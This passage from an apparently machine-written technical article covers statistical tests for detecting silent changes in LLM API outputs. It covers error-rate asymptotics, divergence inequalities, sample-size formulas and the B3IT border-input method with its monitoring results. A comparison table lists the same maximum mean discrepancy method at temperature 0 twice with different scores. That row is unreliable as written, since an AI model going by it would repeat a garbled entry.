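Hoeffding's result connects the two cases. If the false-alarm probability α must fall as e^(−nr) for some rate r, the best rate for β is the smallest KL(P′‖Q) among distributions P′ with KL(P′‖P) ≤ r. A larger r makes β fall more slowly, and the two rates are equal when r is the Chernoff information.

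These results describe rates and ignore factors that grow or shrink more slowly than an exponential, but those factors matter at practical sample sizes. For the even split with both error rates at 5%, dividing log 20 by C gives 59,900 outputs, more than twice the true number. The estimate improves only slowly as the error rates fall. With both at one in a million, it is about 276,000 outputs, and the true number is about 226,000.

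The error can be much larger when the two limits differ. Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, compared several approximations for 50 outputs and a yes/no event with probability 0.6 under P and 0.25 under Q. Stein's rate gives a miss probability of about one in a million regardless of α. The true minimum is 0.098 when α is 0.00006, and it is still 0.001 when α is 0.016. For the smaller α, Strassen's refinement, which adds a normal approximation, gives 84.2, which is impossible for a probability. Hoeffding's rate gives 0.804, or 0.083 with the correction that Lungu and Kontoyiannis add.

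### When false alarms must be much rarer than misses

A monitor that checks a service every hour with α = 5% raises more than one false alarm a day on average. At α = 0.1%, it raises one about every six weeks. Testers therefore often set α far below the miss probability, β. The number of extra outputs this requires depends on the kind of change and, for rare tokens, also on its direction. In the table, the false-alarm limit gets stricter while the miss probability stays at 5% or less, and no test uses random alarms.

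| Change | α = 5% | α = 0.1% | α = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token appears (0 to 1%) | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| Token disappears (1% to 0) | 299 | 688 | 1,375 |
| Even split (50% to 51%) | about 27,050 | about 56,000 | about 102,300 |

For a token that appears, the test never gives a false alarm, so a stricter limit on false alarms doesn't require more outputs. If the token disappears instead, the only evidence is its absence. An unchanged service produces n outputs without the token with probability 0.99^n, and this must be at most α. Once n is large enough to meet this limit, the test never misses the change. With α = 0.1%, the best possible power is 2% after 300 outputs, 42% after 600, and 100% after 688. For the even split, reversing the direction barely changes the numbers.

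Neither asymptotic rule captures this difference. Chernoff information and h² are the same in both directions. For the disappearing token, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, so Stein's lemma implies only that β falls faster than any exponential, not that the tester has to wait for 688 outputs.

Pensia and colleagues derived a formula for unequal errors that holds at finite n. It assumes that h² is at most 0.125 and that both errors are at most 1/8, and it is correct up to constant factors that depend on neither the distributions nor the errors. They first combine the two limits into one. When α is the smaller error, this means giving a change the prior probability a = α/(α + β) and allowing an average error of δ = αβ/(α + β). A miss probability of β alone would use up this allowance, and so would a false-alarm probability of α alone. The formula then has three cases:

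- If β is at least 1%, n is of order 1/(1 − Σ Q(x)^(1−λ) P(x)^λ), with λ = log 2/(2 log(1/a)).
- If β is at most a, which roughly means that α is no smaller than β², n is of order log(1/δ)/h², as asymptotic theory predicts.
- In between, n is about log(1/β) times the number needed for an easier test, with a miss probability of 1/4 and a prior closer to one half. The tester repeats the easier test and takes a majority vote, and the proof shows that no other method does much better.

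When the errors are equal, λ is ½ and the first expression is 1/h². As α falls, λ approaches zero, and the denominator approaches the probability under Q of outputs that are impossible under P. That probability is 0.01 for the appearing token, so n stops growing, but it is zero for the disappearing token, so n keeps growing with log(1/α).

The asymptotic estimate of n is log(1/δ) divided by the Chernoff information. With α = 0.1% and β = 5%, this gives about 690 outputs for both tokens, which is right for the disappearing token but more than twice the number required for the appearing one. With α at one in a million, the estimate for the appearing token is 4.6 times the required number. The error keeps growing as α falls, because the required number stays at 299.

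The constants in the new formula are still too loose for planning a test. Taken at face value, its first case gives 110 outputs for the appearing token and 1,130 for the disappearing one, instead of 299 and 688. Kazemi and colleagues replaced the three cases with a single formula. If β is at most 1/16 and α is no larger than β, it becomes

n ≈ λ log(1/β) / (−log Σ Q(x)^λ P(x)^(1−λ)), with λ = log(1/α) / (log(1/α) + log(1/β)).

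The number of outputs needed to reduce the average error to δ lies between half and twice this value, apart from rounding. For the two tokens, the formula gives 298.1 and 687.3, which round up to the exact answers.

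## What happens to the sample size when the change is small?

In the even split (50% to 51%), each answer's likelihood ratio differs from 1 by only 2%. When every ratio is this close to 1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the squared Hellinger distance and the chi-square divergence become multiples of one another, and a short formula gives the sample size. A tester can use the same mathematics to find the prompts that make a tiny change in a model's weights easy to detect.

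### Why most divergences agree about small changes

Let u(x) = (Q(x) − P(x))/P(x) be the relative change in the probability of output x, so that the likelihood ratio is 1 + u(x). Write E for an average under P. Then E[u] = 0, because P and Q both sum to 1, and E[u²] is χ²(Q‖P). Expanding the other divergences in powers of u gives

KL(Q‖P) = E[(1 + u) log(1 + u)] = E[u + u²/2 − u³/6 + …]

KL(P‖Q) = E[−log(1 + u)] = E[−u + u²/2 − u³/3 + …]

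h²(P, Q) = 1 − E[√(1 + u)] = E[−u/2 + u²/8 − u³/16 + …]

The linear terms in u average to zero, and when u is small the terms in u³ and higher hardly matter, so both KL divergences are about χ²/2 and h² is about χ²/8. For the even split, χ² is 0.0004, KL is 0.0002 in either direction and h² is 0.00005.

*Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) gives the general rule that, for small changes, any divergence that averages a function f of the likelihood ratio is approximately f″(1)/2 times χ², provided f″(1) is positive. Swapping P and Q doesn't change this leading term. These divergences therefore rank small changes in the same order, so a tester can use whichever is easiest to compute.

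Total variation is the exception because its function, |u|/2, has a corner at zero and therefore no second derivative there. The distance shrinks in proportion to u rather than u². Total variation can also rank small changes differently. Moving an answer from 10% to 11% gives the same total variation distance as moving it from 50% to 51%, 0.01, but its χ² is 0.0011, almost three times as large.

A change is small here if the relative change in each output's probability is small. The refund chatbot's output distribution shifted by only 0.02, but that tripled the probability of "Maybe", a relative change of u = 2. Half of χ² is then 0.020, while the two KL divergences are 0.009 and 0.013. If the 0.02 goes to "No" instead, half of χ² is 0.00098 and the KL divergences are 0.00095 and 0.00096.

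*Regularized Estimation of Information via High Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) cautions that half of χ² only approximates KL, which can be larger but never exceeds χ² itself. When a token's probability falls from 1% to zero, χ²(Q‖P) is 0.0101 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.01005, about twice the approximate value of 0.00505.

### Fisher information

Changes usually come from moving something continuous, such as a temperature or a weight. Suppose the output distribution depends on a parameter θ, which moves by a small amount δ. Each output's relative change u(x) is then about δ times the derivative of log P(x) with respect to θ. Squaring and averaging gives

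χ² ≈ δ² I(θ) and KL ≈ δ² I(θ)/2,

where the Fisher information I(θ) is the average squared derivative of the log probability. Wolpert, in *Testing and Kullback-Liebler Divergence*, derives the KL version from a second-order Taylor expansion, and *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) states it as a limit for sufficiently regular models. A set of course notes, *Lecture notes*, explains part of that condition for χ²: finite Fisher information at the starting value isn't enough, and it must also be finite almost everywhere on an interval around it.

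For a yes/no answer with probability p, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)). It equals 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.01, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. A small shift of a given size is therefore easier to detect in a rare answer than in a common one.

Temperature works the same way. If we take 1/T as the parameter, the derivative of an output's log probability is its logit minus the average logit, so the Fisher information is the variance of the logits under the output distribution. For the refund chatbot at T = 1, this variance is about 0.317. Raising the temperature to 1.05 lowers 1/T by 0.048, which gives χ² ≈ 0.0007, compared with an exact value of 0.0008.

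### The sample-size formula

Wolpert treats the log likelihood ratio of a batch as a random walk that takes one step per output. The average step is −KL(P‖Q) if the service hasn't changed and +KL(Q‖P) if it has. For a small change these averages are −χ²/2 and +χ²/2, and the variance of a step is about χ² in both cases.

After n steps, the two possible means are therefore nχ² apart, and the walk has a standard deviation of √(nχ²). That puts the means √(nχ²) standard deviations apart. Let z_α be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. The alarm threshold has to lie z_α standard deviations above the unchanged mean and z_β below the changed one, so √(nχ²) must equal z_α + z_β, and

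n = (z_α + z_β)² / χ².

With both errors at 5%, the numerator is 10.8. A tester then needs about 27,055 outputs for the even split, almost exactly the earlier answer, and about 13,600 for the chatbot whose temperature rises to 1.05. Lowering α to 0.1% raises the numerator to 22.4, and lowering it to one in a million raises it to 40.9.

Halving every deviation Q(x) − P(x) divides χ² by four, so the required sample size quadruples. The formula also assumes that the tester knows in advance which change to test for. The likelihood ratio weights each output by u(x), and a tester who doesn't know which outputs have gained probability can't set those weights.

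The formula fails for the original refund chatbot, where the probability of "Maybe" triples. It gives a sample size of 267 outputs, but the Hellinger bound shows that any test needs at least 302. Putting Q in the denominator of χ² instead gives 777, while a working test used 530. A large gap between the results from the two versions of χ² is a warning that the relative change is too big for the formula to apply.

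### When the change adds a new output

If P gives an output zero probability and Q does not, u is infinite and the expansion does not apply. For a new token with probability ε, h² is 1 − √(1 − ε), or about ε/2. Because h² shrinks in proportion to ε instead of ε², the required sample size grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The table shows how many outputs are needed for 5% errors as the shift gets smaller.

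| Shift in probability | Even split (up from 50%) | New token (up from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | about 27,050 | 299 |
| 0.5 points | about 108,200 | 598 |
| 0.1 points | about 2.7 million | 2,995 |

A token that was very rare, but not absent, can be treated as new or can follow the quadratic rule, depending on how much its frequency rises. Suppose it used to appear once in 100,000 outputs. If its frequency rises by a full percentage point, a tester can treat it as new, since the chance of seeing it in 299 outputs from the old model is only 0.3%. If its frequency rises by one in a million, u is 0.1 and the quadratic rule applies. The test then takes about 108 million outputs, or 433 million if the rise is half as large.

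### When the change reaches only some requests

When a routing error sends a fraction ρ of requests to a distribution R, every difference Q(x) − P(x) is ρ times R(x) − P(x), so

TV(P, Q) = ρ TV(P, R) and χ²(Q‖P) = ρ² χ²(R‖P).

Both follow from the definitions and are exact, even if R is far from P. If χ²(R‖P) is finite, a small enough ρ makes the change in the overall distribution small.

In the worst hour of Anthropic's routing error, 16% of requests were misrouted (ρ = 0.16). At that share, total variation falls to 16% of its undiluted value and χ² to 2.56%, so a test aimed at a small change needs 39 times as many outputs as it would if every request were misrouted. At 0.8%, the share in early August, it needs 15,625 times as many. The table assumes that the service routes each request independently.

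| Share of requests affected | Even split | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 27,050 | 299 |
| 16% | about 1.06 million | 1,871 |
| 0.8% | about 423 million | 37,446 |

The new token again follows the linear rule, so at 16% it needs only about six times as many outputs. The refund chatbot falls in between, needing roughly 12,000 outputs at 16% instead of roughly 500, or about 23 times as many.

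Testing parts of the traffic separately can avoid much of this increase in sample size. Suppose a provider serves six regions equally and one of them gets the even-split change. Pooling all six gives ρ = 1/6 and requires about 974,000 outputs. Testing each region separately, with the 5% false-alarm allowance divided equally among the six tests, requires about 245,000 outputs across all six regions.

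### Choosing the prompt and the temperature

A tester can't control how much a provider changes a model's weights, but can usually choose the prompt and temperature, which determine how much a given weight change affects the outputs. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues work out which prompts and temperatures make small changes easiest to detect.

They look only at the first token that a model produces on one prompt. They write the change as a step of length ε in a direction h through the space of all the model's parameters. The Jacobian J is a matrix that records how fast each token's probability changes with each parameter, so the step moves the vector of probabilities p by about εJh. The strength of the evidence is a signal-to-noise ratio:

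SNR²(h) = (Jh)ᵀ F⁻¹ (Jh), with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

F is the covariance matrix of a single output, and its inverse is the Fisher information matrix of the token probabilities. The calculation leaves out one token because its probability follows from the others. SNR² is the sum of (Jh)_i²/p_i over all tokens. For a small step, this sum is χ² divided by ε².

Their theorem fixes the false-alarm probability α and lets n grow while the step shrinks as ε = s/√n, for a constant s. With a fixed step, enough outputs would make detection certain, and with a step that shrank faster, detection would become impossible. At this rate, the best test's miss probability settles at

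β → Φ(z_α − s·SNR(h)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Since s·SNR is √(nχ²), solving for n gives the sample-size formula again. For the even split with 10,000 outputs, √(nχ²) is 2, and the limiting power at α = 5% is 64%.

What the theorem adds is a link to the inside of a language model. Let v_i be the speed at which the logit of token i moves as the parameters move in direction h. The signal-to-noise ratio then simplifies to

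SNR²(h) = Var(v)/T²,

where the variance weights each token by its probability. If all the logits rise together, the variance is zero and the outputs don't change.

Lowering the temperature divides the variance by a smaller T², but it can also shrink the variance by concentrating the probability on fewer tokens. If one token leads the others by a gap Δ, every other token's probability is at most e^(−Δ/T). This falls much faster than 1/T² grows, so SNR² goes to zero. If two or more tokens tie for the lead, they share the probability equally at any low temperature, so the variance approaches a positive value and SNR² grows without limit. Chauvin and colleagues call this split a phase transition and use the term "border inputs" for prompts with such a tie.

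The exception is a change that changes all the tied logits at the same rate. The paper proves that almost no direction h does this, because the model's last layer, which computes the logits, has separate weights for each token.

### A tie and a clear winner

Suppose an update changes the gap between the top two logits by 0.001. On a border input, where both tokens had probability 0.5, one of them now has probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.001/T)) at temperature T. The table compares this prompt with one where the top token's logit lead shrinks from 1 to 0.999. The sample sizes are for 5% error rates.

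| Temperature | TV, tie | Outputs, tie | TV, clear winner | Outputs, clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00025 | 43 million | 0.00020 | 55 million |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 433,000 | 0.0000005 | 2.4 billion |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 4,300 | about 10^−45 | about 10^46 |
| 0.001 | 0.23 | about 50 | about 10^−434 | about 10^435 |

At temperature 1, a prompt whose top two tokens are tied and a prompt with a clear winner are almost equally good for detecting the change. At 0.01, the test is practical with the tied prompt, but a tester using the other prompt would see the same token every time, before and after the update. The prompt with a clear winner is most sensitive at an intermediate temperature, around 0.42 for a logit gap of 1, but even there the test takes about 25 million outputs.

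SNR² grows without limit only for infinitesimal changes. Once the gap has moved by more than the temperature, the expansion overstates the evidence. At T = 0.0001, SNR² predicts χ² = 25, but the true value is just under 1, the maximum when the old model gives two tokens equal probability. At that temperature the changed model gives the same token practically every time, so on this prompt a tiny change in the weights has produced a support mismatch. A tester who knows which token the changed model favors needs only five outputs, since the old model would produce that token five times in a row with probability 3.1%.

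### The B3IT test

Chauvin and colleagues base their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), on this effect. B3IT needs only sample access. The first stage sends very short prompts to the service, up to three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows, usually zero. A prompt counts as a border input if its responses begin with different tokens.

Trying each prompt three times is a compromise between missing ties and wasting requests. Suppose a fraction f of the candidates are ties between two equally likely tokens, and each of the rest always returns the same token. Finding one tie then takes an average of 4/f requests with two tries per prompt and 4/f − 2/3 with three. Four tries are better only if more than three quarters of the candidates are ties. At f = 1%, two, three and four tries take an average of 400, 399 and 456 requests, so the choice between two and three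 makes little difference.

The tester then collects n₁ reference outputs on each border input and later compares them with n₂ new ones. The basic test raises an alarm if either batch contains a token that the other lacks. Assume that the service picks uniformly among k tied tokens. If nothing has changed, a false alarm requires at least one batch to miss a token, so

α ≤ k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂.

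If the model has changed, the test misses only when every output in both batches belongs to the tokens that the old and new sets share. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the old and new sets that these common tokens make up. Then

β ≤ p₁^n₁ p₂^n₂.

When a model goes from choosing equally among k tied tokens to always choosing one of them, p₁ is 1/k and p₂ is 1, so the limit is k^(−n₁). With two tied tokens and 50 reference outputs, the limit is about 10^−15.

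The method's weak point is false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues' experiments use 50 reference outputs and only three new ones. For a two-way tie, the bound on α is then 25%, which is almost exactly the true value, because three outputs from an unchanged tie are all the same a quarter of the time. For a three-way tie, three outputs miss at least one of the tied tokens 78% of the time. The published algorithm raises an alarm if any border input shows a mismatch, so with five two-way ties the false-alarm probability would be 76%. Taking eight new outputs per prompt would bring that probability below 4%.

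The paper also proves a lower bound on α + β for a two-way tie that collapses to one token. With n outputs in each batch, no test can have a sum below 2^(−(n+1)). For a known pair of distributions, the lowest possible sum is 1 − TV. Here TV is 1 − 2^(−n), so the sum must be at least 2^(−n), which is twice the paper's bound. With three new outputs, this higher bound is 12.5%, while the support test's sum is about 25%. Some of that difference comes from not knowing which of the two tokens will survive.

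In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues replace the yes/no rule with a score, the total variation distance between the reference and new frequencies on each prompt, averaged over the prompts. Suppose the reference frequencies are exactly even. Three new outputs that agree give a distance of 1/2, and a two-to-one split gives 1/6, so an unchanged tie averages 0.25. If all five ties collapse, the score is 0.5. An unchanged model reaches 0.5 only if the new outputs agree on all five prompts, which has probability (1/4)^5, or about 0.1%. With the same fifteen outputs, the score gives a far better test than the any-mismatch rule, though a monitor that ran it every hour would still raise eight or nine false alarms a year.

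### Detection accuracy and cost

Chauvin and colleagues first tested B3IT on nine open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used TinyChange, a benchmark of small controlled changes that they introduced with their log-probability tracking method. The changes were fine-tuning for 1 to 4,096 steps, removing between a millionth and all of the weights, and adding random noise to the weights. They found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs out of 20,000 short prompts per model.

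Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. Fifty outputs gave higher accuracy when split evenly over five prompts than when they all came from one. The final setup used five prompts with three outputs each.

| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
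| B3IT | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy test, temperature 0 | 0.61 | about the same |
| Maximum mean discrepancy test, temperature 0 | 0.88 | $67 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Among methods that use only text, B3IT was the only one to reach 0.90 at any cost tested, and the maximum mean discrepancy test came closest to it. Log-probability tracking did somewhat better than B3IT, but it requires the service to return log probabilities. B3IT still scored 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning, the smallest fine-tuning change in the benchmark.

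The area under the curve averages over all false-alarm rates, including rates of 30% or 50% that would make an hourly monitor useless. A score of 0.90 therefore doesn't determine how many changes B3IT would catch at a false-alarm probability of 0.1%.

The method also depends on finding border inputs on real services. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 95 endpoints (73%) with 1,000 single-token prompts, and on 99 (76%) with 2,000. Including models that must produce hidden or visible reasoning before they answer raised the total to 102 (78%), but required extra tokens per request. Only 91 endpoints (69%) had the five border inputs that the standard configuration uses. Two endpoints hid the reasoning, so they couldn't observe the first token.

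A border input for one provider's copy of a model was more likely to be a border input for another provider's copy (odds ratio 2.4), but barely more likely to be one for a different model (1.07). Testers therefore have to search again for each new model. Raising the temperature above zero yields more border inputs, but they are less selective, because prompts with a less exact tie also start to vary.

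### Eight changes in 23 days

The live monitoring used an earlier set of 93 endpoints, and 53 of them had at least one border input. Chauvin and colleagues took 50 reference outputs per prompt, then three new ones every 24 hours for 23 days. Hourly checks at these endpoints' average prices would have cost $0.52 per endpoint per year, plus less than half a cent to find the border inputs.

Chauvin and colleagues counted a change when the average total variation distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this rule. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a larger model. Two more changes involved DeepSeek-V3-0324, on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had announced a replacement for that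 model on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that these two providers may have made a similar swap. The remaining five changes have no outside confirmation.

Random sampling probably doesn't explain eight shifts that each lasted four days. If daily checks were independent, an unchanged endpoint with five even ties would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching 0.5 on four given days in a row. But the rule doesn't distinguish a new model from a lasting change in the hardware or software that runs it.

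The rule is also better at detecting model replacements than small updates. A different model often produces tokens that the old one never did, which pushes the distance toward 1. If two tokens were equally likely and the model now always produces one of them, the distance is 0.5, right at the threshold. If their reference frequencies were 70% and 30% and the model now always produces the likelier one, the distance is only 0.3. The rule may therefore have missed small changes to the endpoints in the study.

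### Where the theory stops applying

Looking only at the first token keeps the cost low, but some changes affect only later tokens. For example, a penalty on repeating words the model has already generated doesn't affect the first token. Single-token prompts would also miss a fault that appears only in long conversations. Chauvin and colleagues leave longer outputs to future work, because each token depends on the ones before it.

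Exact ties are another difficulty. Two real-valued logits have zero probability of being exactly equal, yet border inputs are common. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to rounding and to nondeterministic computation. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, values between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125, so logits that differ by less can round to the same number. If a server rounds its logits this way, an update that would shift a logit by 0.001 either leaves the rounded value unchanged or moves it by a whole step. The theory assumes that probabilities change smoothly with the weights, and at this scale they don't. Using several border inputs helps, since a jump on any of them is evidence of a change.

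At temperature zero, a server is supposed to take the top token without a random draw, so a uniform draw among tied tokens may not describe any nondeterminism that remains. Chauvin and colleagues cite work by Thinking Machines Lab, which traced differences between identical requests to the number of requests that a server processes together. The split between two nearly tied tokens could then shift with the server's load and look like a change in the model when there was none. Requests that arrive together could also share the same numerical error, which would violate the error bounds' assumption that outputs are independent. Chauvin and colleagues mixed their queries with simulated traffic in the benchmark experiments to reproduce this noise.

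Real services also behave differently at temperature zero than the theory predicts. As the temperature falls, the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit, but on many endpoints it jumps to a different value at exactly zero. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, calls this an unsolved mystery. He suspects that providers hard-code some behavior at zero, but does not think this should cause such a jump. A tester should collect the reference and new outputs at the same temperature, because a switch from 0 to 0.001 could look like a changed model.

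## What do the inequalities between divergences guarantee?

The best possible test on n outputs has an error sum of 1 − TV(P^n, Q^n), but the total variation distance TV is hard to compute for large n. The Kullback-Leibler divergence and the squared Hellinger distance are easy to compute for any n, because KL adds over independent outputs and 1 − h² multiplies. Inequalities use these two quantities to bound total variation. An upper bound shows that every test fails with too few outputs, and a lower bound shows that some test succeeds. Total variation is symmetric in P and Q, so an upper bound that uses KL(P‖Q) also holds with KL(Q‖P), and a tester can use the smaller one.

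### Pinsker's inequality

The best-known limit is Pinsker's inequality:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2)

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, first proves for yes/no answers that the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. Suppose "Yes" has probability p under P and a smaller probability q under Q, and let f(x) = p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x). The KL divergence is then f(p) − f(q), and the slope of f at x is (p − x)/(x(1 − x)). Since x(1 − x) is never above 1/4, the slope is at least 4(p − x) between q and p. Integrating from q to p gives a KL divergence of at least 2(p − q)², and p − q is the total variation distance. If q is larger than p, the same argument works for "No".

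With more than two possible outputs, the tester can pick any event A and record only whether it happened. By the data-processing property, this summary can't raise the KL divergence, so KL(P‖Q) is at least 2(P(A) − Q(A))². Choosing the event with the largest difference in probability gives Pinsker's inequality.

For the even split (50% to 51%), Pinsker's limit is 0.0100003 and the true distance is 0.01, so no smaller constant would work. The limit is much looser for rare tokens. When a new token appears in 1% of outputs, the smaller KL divergence is 0.01005 and the limit is 0.071, seven times the true distance. Once KL exceeds 2, the limit is above 1. Canonne points out that Pinsker's inequality then cannot show that TV is below 1, although TV is below 1 whenever KL is finite.

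### The Hellinger bounds and Bretagnolle-Huber

The squared Hellinger distance limits total variation from both sides:

h² ≤ TV ≤ √(h²(2 − h²))

To prove both halves, take the smaller and the larger of P(x) and Q(x) for each output. The smaller values add up to 1 − TV and the larger ones to 1 + TV. The smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product, so 1 − TV ≤ 1 − h², which is the left half. For the right half, the product P(x)Q(x) is also the larger value times the smaller one, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

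(1 − h²)² = (Σ √(max × min))² ≤ (Σ max)(Σ min) = (1 + TV)(1 − TV) = 1 − TV².

When the total variation distance is 0.01, h² can therefore take any value from 0.00005 to 0.01. The even split is almost exactly at the bottom of this range. h² reaches 0.01 in a swap, where the old model produces token A in 1% of outputs and never produces B, while the new model produces B in 1% and never produces A.

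One more step leads back to KL. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log(1 − h²) = log Σ P(x) √(Q(x)/P(x)) ≥ Σ P(x) log √(Q(x)/P(x)) = −KL(P‖Q)/2.

Hence (1 − h²)² is at least e^(−KL). Together with the Cauchy-Schwarz step, this gives the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(P‖Q)))

The Bretagnolle-Huber limit on total variation stays below 1 for every finite KL. At KL = 3 it is 0.975, while Pinsker's is 1.22. Bretagnolle-Huber is tighter than Pinsker above a KL of about 1.6, and Canonne shows that below that point it is never worse by more than a factor of √2. Its proof uses the squared Hellinger distance, h², as an intermediate step, so computing h² directly always gives a limit at least as good.

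Yes/no examples are enough to check inequalities of this kind. *On Pairs of f-divergences and their Joint Range* (2010) proves that the pairs of values two f-divergences can take together form the convex hull of the pairs possible for two-outcome distributions. Each inequality here allows a convex set of pairs, so if it holds for yes/no answers, it holds for a vocabulary of any size.

### From a limit to a least sample size

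If both errors are at most δ, TV(P^n, Q^n) must be at least 1 − 2δ. Solving the Hellinger limit for n gave a least sample size earlier, and the other two limits can be solved in the same way. With L = log(1/(4δ(1 − δ))), the results are

Pinsker: n ≥ 2(1 − 2δ)² / KL

Bretagnolle-Huber: n ≥ L / KL

Hellinger: n ≥ L / (−2 log(1 − h²))

The table applies them to the even split, for which KL is 0.0002 and h² is 0.00005. The third row uses the earlier limit from applying the data-processing property to the test's verdict. When both error rates equal δ, n × KL must be at least (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ).

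| Bound | Both errors 5% | Both errors 0.1% | Both errors one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 8,100 | 9,960 | 10,000 |
| Bretagnolle-Huber | 8,300 | 27,600 | 62,100 |
| KL of the verdict | 13,250 | 34,500 | 69,100 |
| Hellinger | 16,600 | 55,200 | 124,300 |
| Outputs needed | about 27,050 | about 95,500 | about 226,000 |

At 5% errors, Pinsker and Bretagnolle-Huber give nearly the same bound. As the target error rate falls, Pinsker's bound cannot rise above about 10,000 outputs (n = 2/KL), because its limit on the distance between batches, √(n × KL/2), reaches 1 there. The true distance never reaches 1, but beyond that point Pinsker's inequality does not rule out a test that makes no errors. The Bretagnolle-Huber limit approaches 1 exponentially without reaching it, so each tenfold reduction in the error rate adds about 11,500 outputs to its bound.

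Even so, the Bretagnolle-Huber bound is too low by a factor of 3.3 at an error rate of 5% and 3.6 at one in a million, and the factor approaches 4 for small changes like this one. *Information tools for analyzing tests* (Garivier, 2023) finds the same factor for two coins with opposite biases and removes it by comparing both with a fair coin halfway between them. On tosses of the fair coin, any test must give one of its two verdicts at least half the time. That verdict is wrong for one of the biased coins. Since the fair coin's tosses are not very improbable under that biased coin, the test must be wrong fairly often.

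For the even split, the halfway point is 50.5%, and its KL divergence from either side is about 0.00005, a quarter of the divergence between the two sides. Using this smaller divergence gives the right constant as the error rates approach zero, but not a valid minimum number of outputs at practical error rates. Garivier's version for finite samples gives a minimum of about 16,100 outputs at 5% error rates, close to the Hellinger bound.

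The Hellinger bound is between 55% and 61% of the true number in all three columns. A tester who has both probabilities can calculate this bound as easily as the others, so Pinsker's inequality is mainly useful when only a KL value is available and the error target is loose.

All of these bounds limit the sum of the two errors, so they are less informative when false alarms must be much rarer than misses. In that case, the E-gamma divergence replaces total variation. Pensia and colleagues note that it has no two-sided inequality with any standard divergence that extends simply to batches, because it can be zero even when the two distributions differ. This happens for the refund chatbot at large γ.

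### Chi-square and changes of unknown direction

The chi-square divergence limits KL from above:

KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1 + χ²(Q‖P))

Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, use Jensen's inequality to prove that KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1 + χ²(Q‖P)). KL(Q‖P) is the average of log(Q/P) under Q, so it is at most the logarithm of the average of Q/P. That average is Σ Q(x)²/P(x), which equals 1 + χ²(Q‖P). The two sides are equal if Q/P is the same for every output that Q can produce, as when a token disappears and the others keep their proportions.

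A tester who can compute KL directly doesn't need this inequality. It helps with mixtures, for which the Carnegie Mellon University notes describe chi-square as often easy to compute. Suppose the share of "Yes" answers may have moved from 50% to either 51% or 49%, and the tester doesn't know which. A test that misses each change at most 5% of the time also misses at most 5% when a fair coin picks the direction. The distribution of the batch after the change is then the average of two product distributions. Its log likelihood ratio is no longer a sum over outputs, so KL doesn't add. But squaring the average produces only products, and

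1 + χ² = ½(1.0004^n + 0.9996^n).

The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality implies that 1 − TV² is at least e^(−KL), which is at least 1/(1 + χ²). If both error rates are 5%, TV must be at least 0.9, so 1 + χ² must be at least 1/0.19, or 5.26. Reaching that value takes about 5,860 outputs. The same calculation gives 4,150 when the direction of the change is known, so the bound reflects the extra difficulty of not knowing the direction. It is still far too low, since the usual two-sided test needs about 32,500 outputs.

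### Why small total variation does not limit KL

Pinsker's inequality shows that a small KL divergence implies a small total variation distance, but a small total variation distance does not imply a small KL divergence. Price and colleagues compare Q = Bernoulli(ε) with P = Bernoulli(0), which is the new-token example with a general probability ε. The total variation distance is ε, which can be arbitrarily small, but KL(Q‖P) is infinite for any ε > 0 because it contains the term ε log(ε/0).

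*f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) gives an upper bound for divergences that average a function f of the likelihood ratio r. Such a divergence is at most total variation times the sum of f(0) and the limit of f(r)/r as r grows, and no smaller multiple works for every pair of distributions. For squared Hellinger distance, f is 1 − √r and the multiple is 1, which gives h² ≤ TV again. For KL(Q‖P), f is r log r, so f(r)/r is log r, which grows without limit, and no finite multiple of total variation bounds the divergence. The same is true of chi-square.

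A reverse inequality becomes possible if no output has a reference probability below some floor P_min. Sason and Verdú prove that

KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1 + 2TV²/P_min).

Replacing each denominator P(x) in the formula for χ²(Q‖P) with P_min cannot lower the total. The sum of the squared differences between Q(x) and P(x) is at most the largest absolute difference times the sum of the absolute differences. The first factor is at most TV and the second is 2TV, so χ² is at most 2TV²/P_min. The chi-square inequality then gives the result. For small distances, this bound is half as large as an earlier one by Csiszár and Talata.

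A tester can prove that a small total variation distance (TV) is hard to detect if the reference probabilities have a floor. Suppose TV is 0.01 and every output has a reference probability of at least 10%. KL is then at most 0.002, and by Bretagnolle-Huber any test with error rates of 5% needs at least 832 outputs. Without a floor, 230 outputs can be enough, as they are for the swap of tokens A and B if the tester guesses at random when neither token has appeared.

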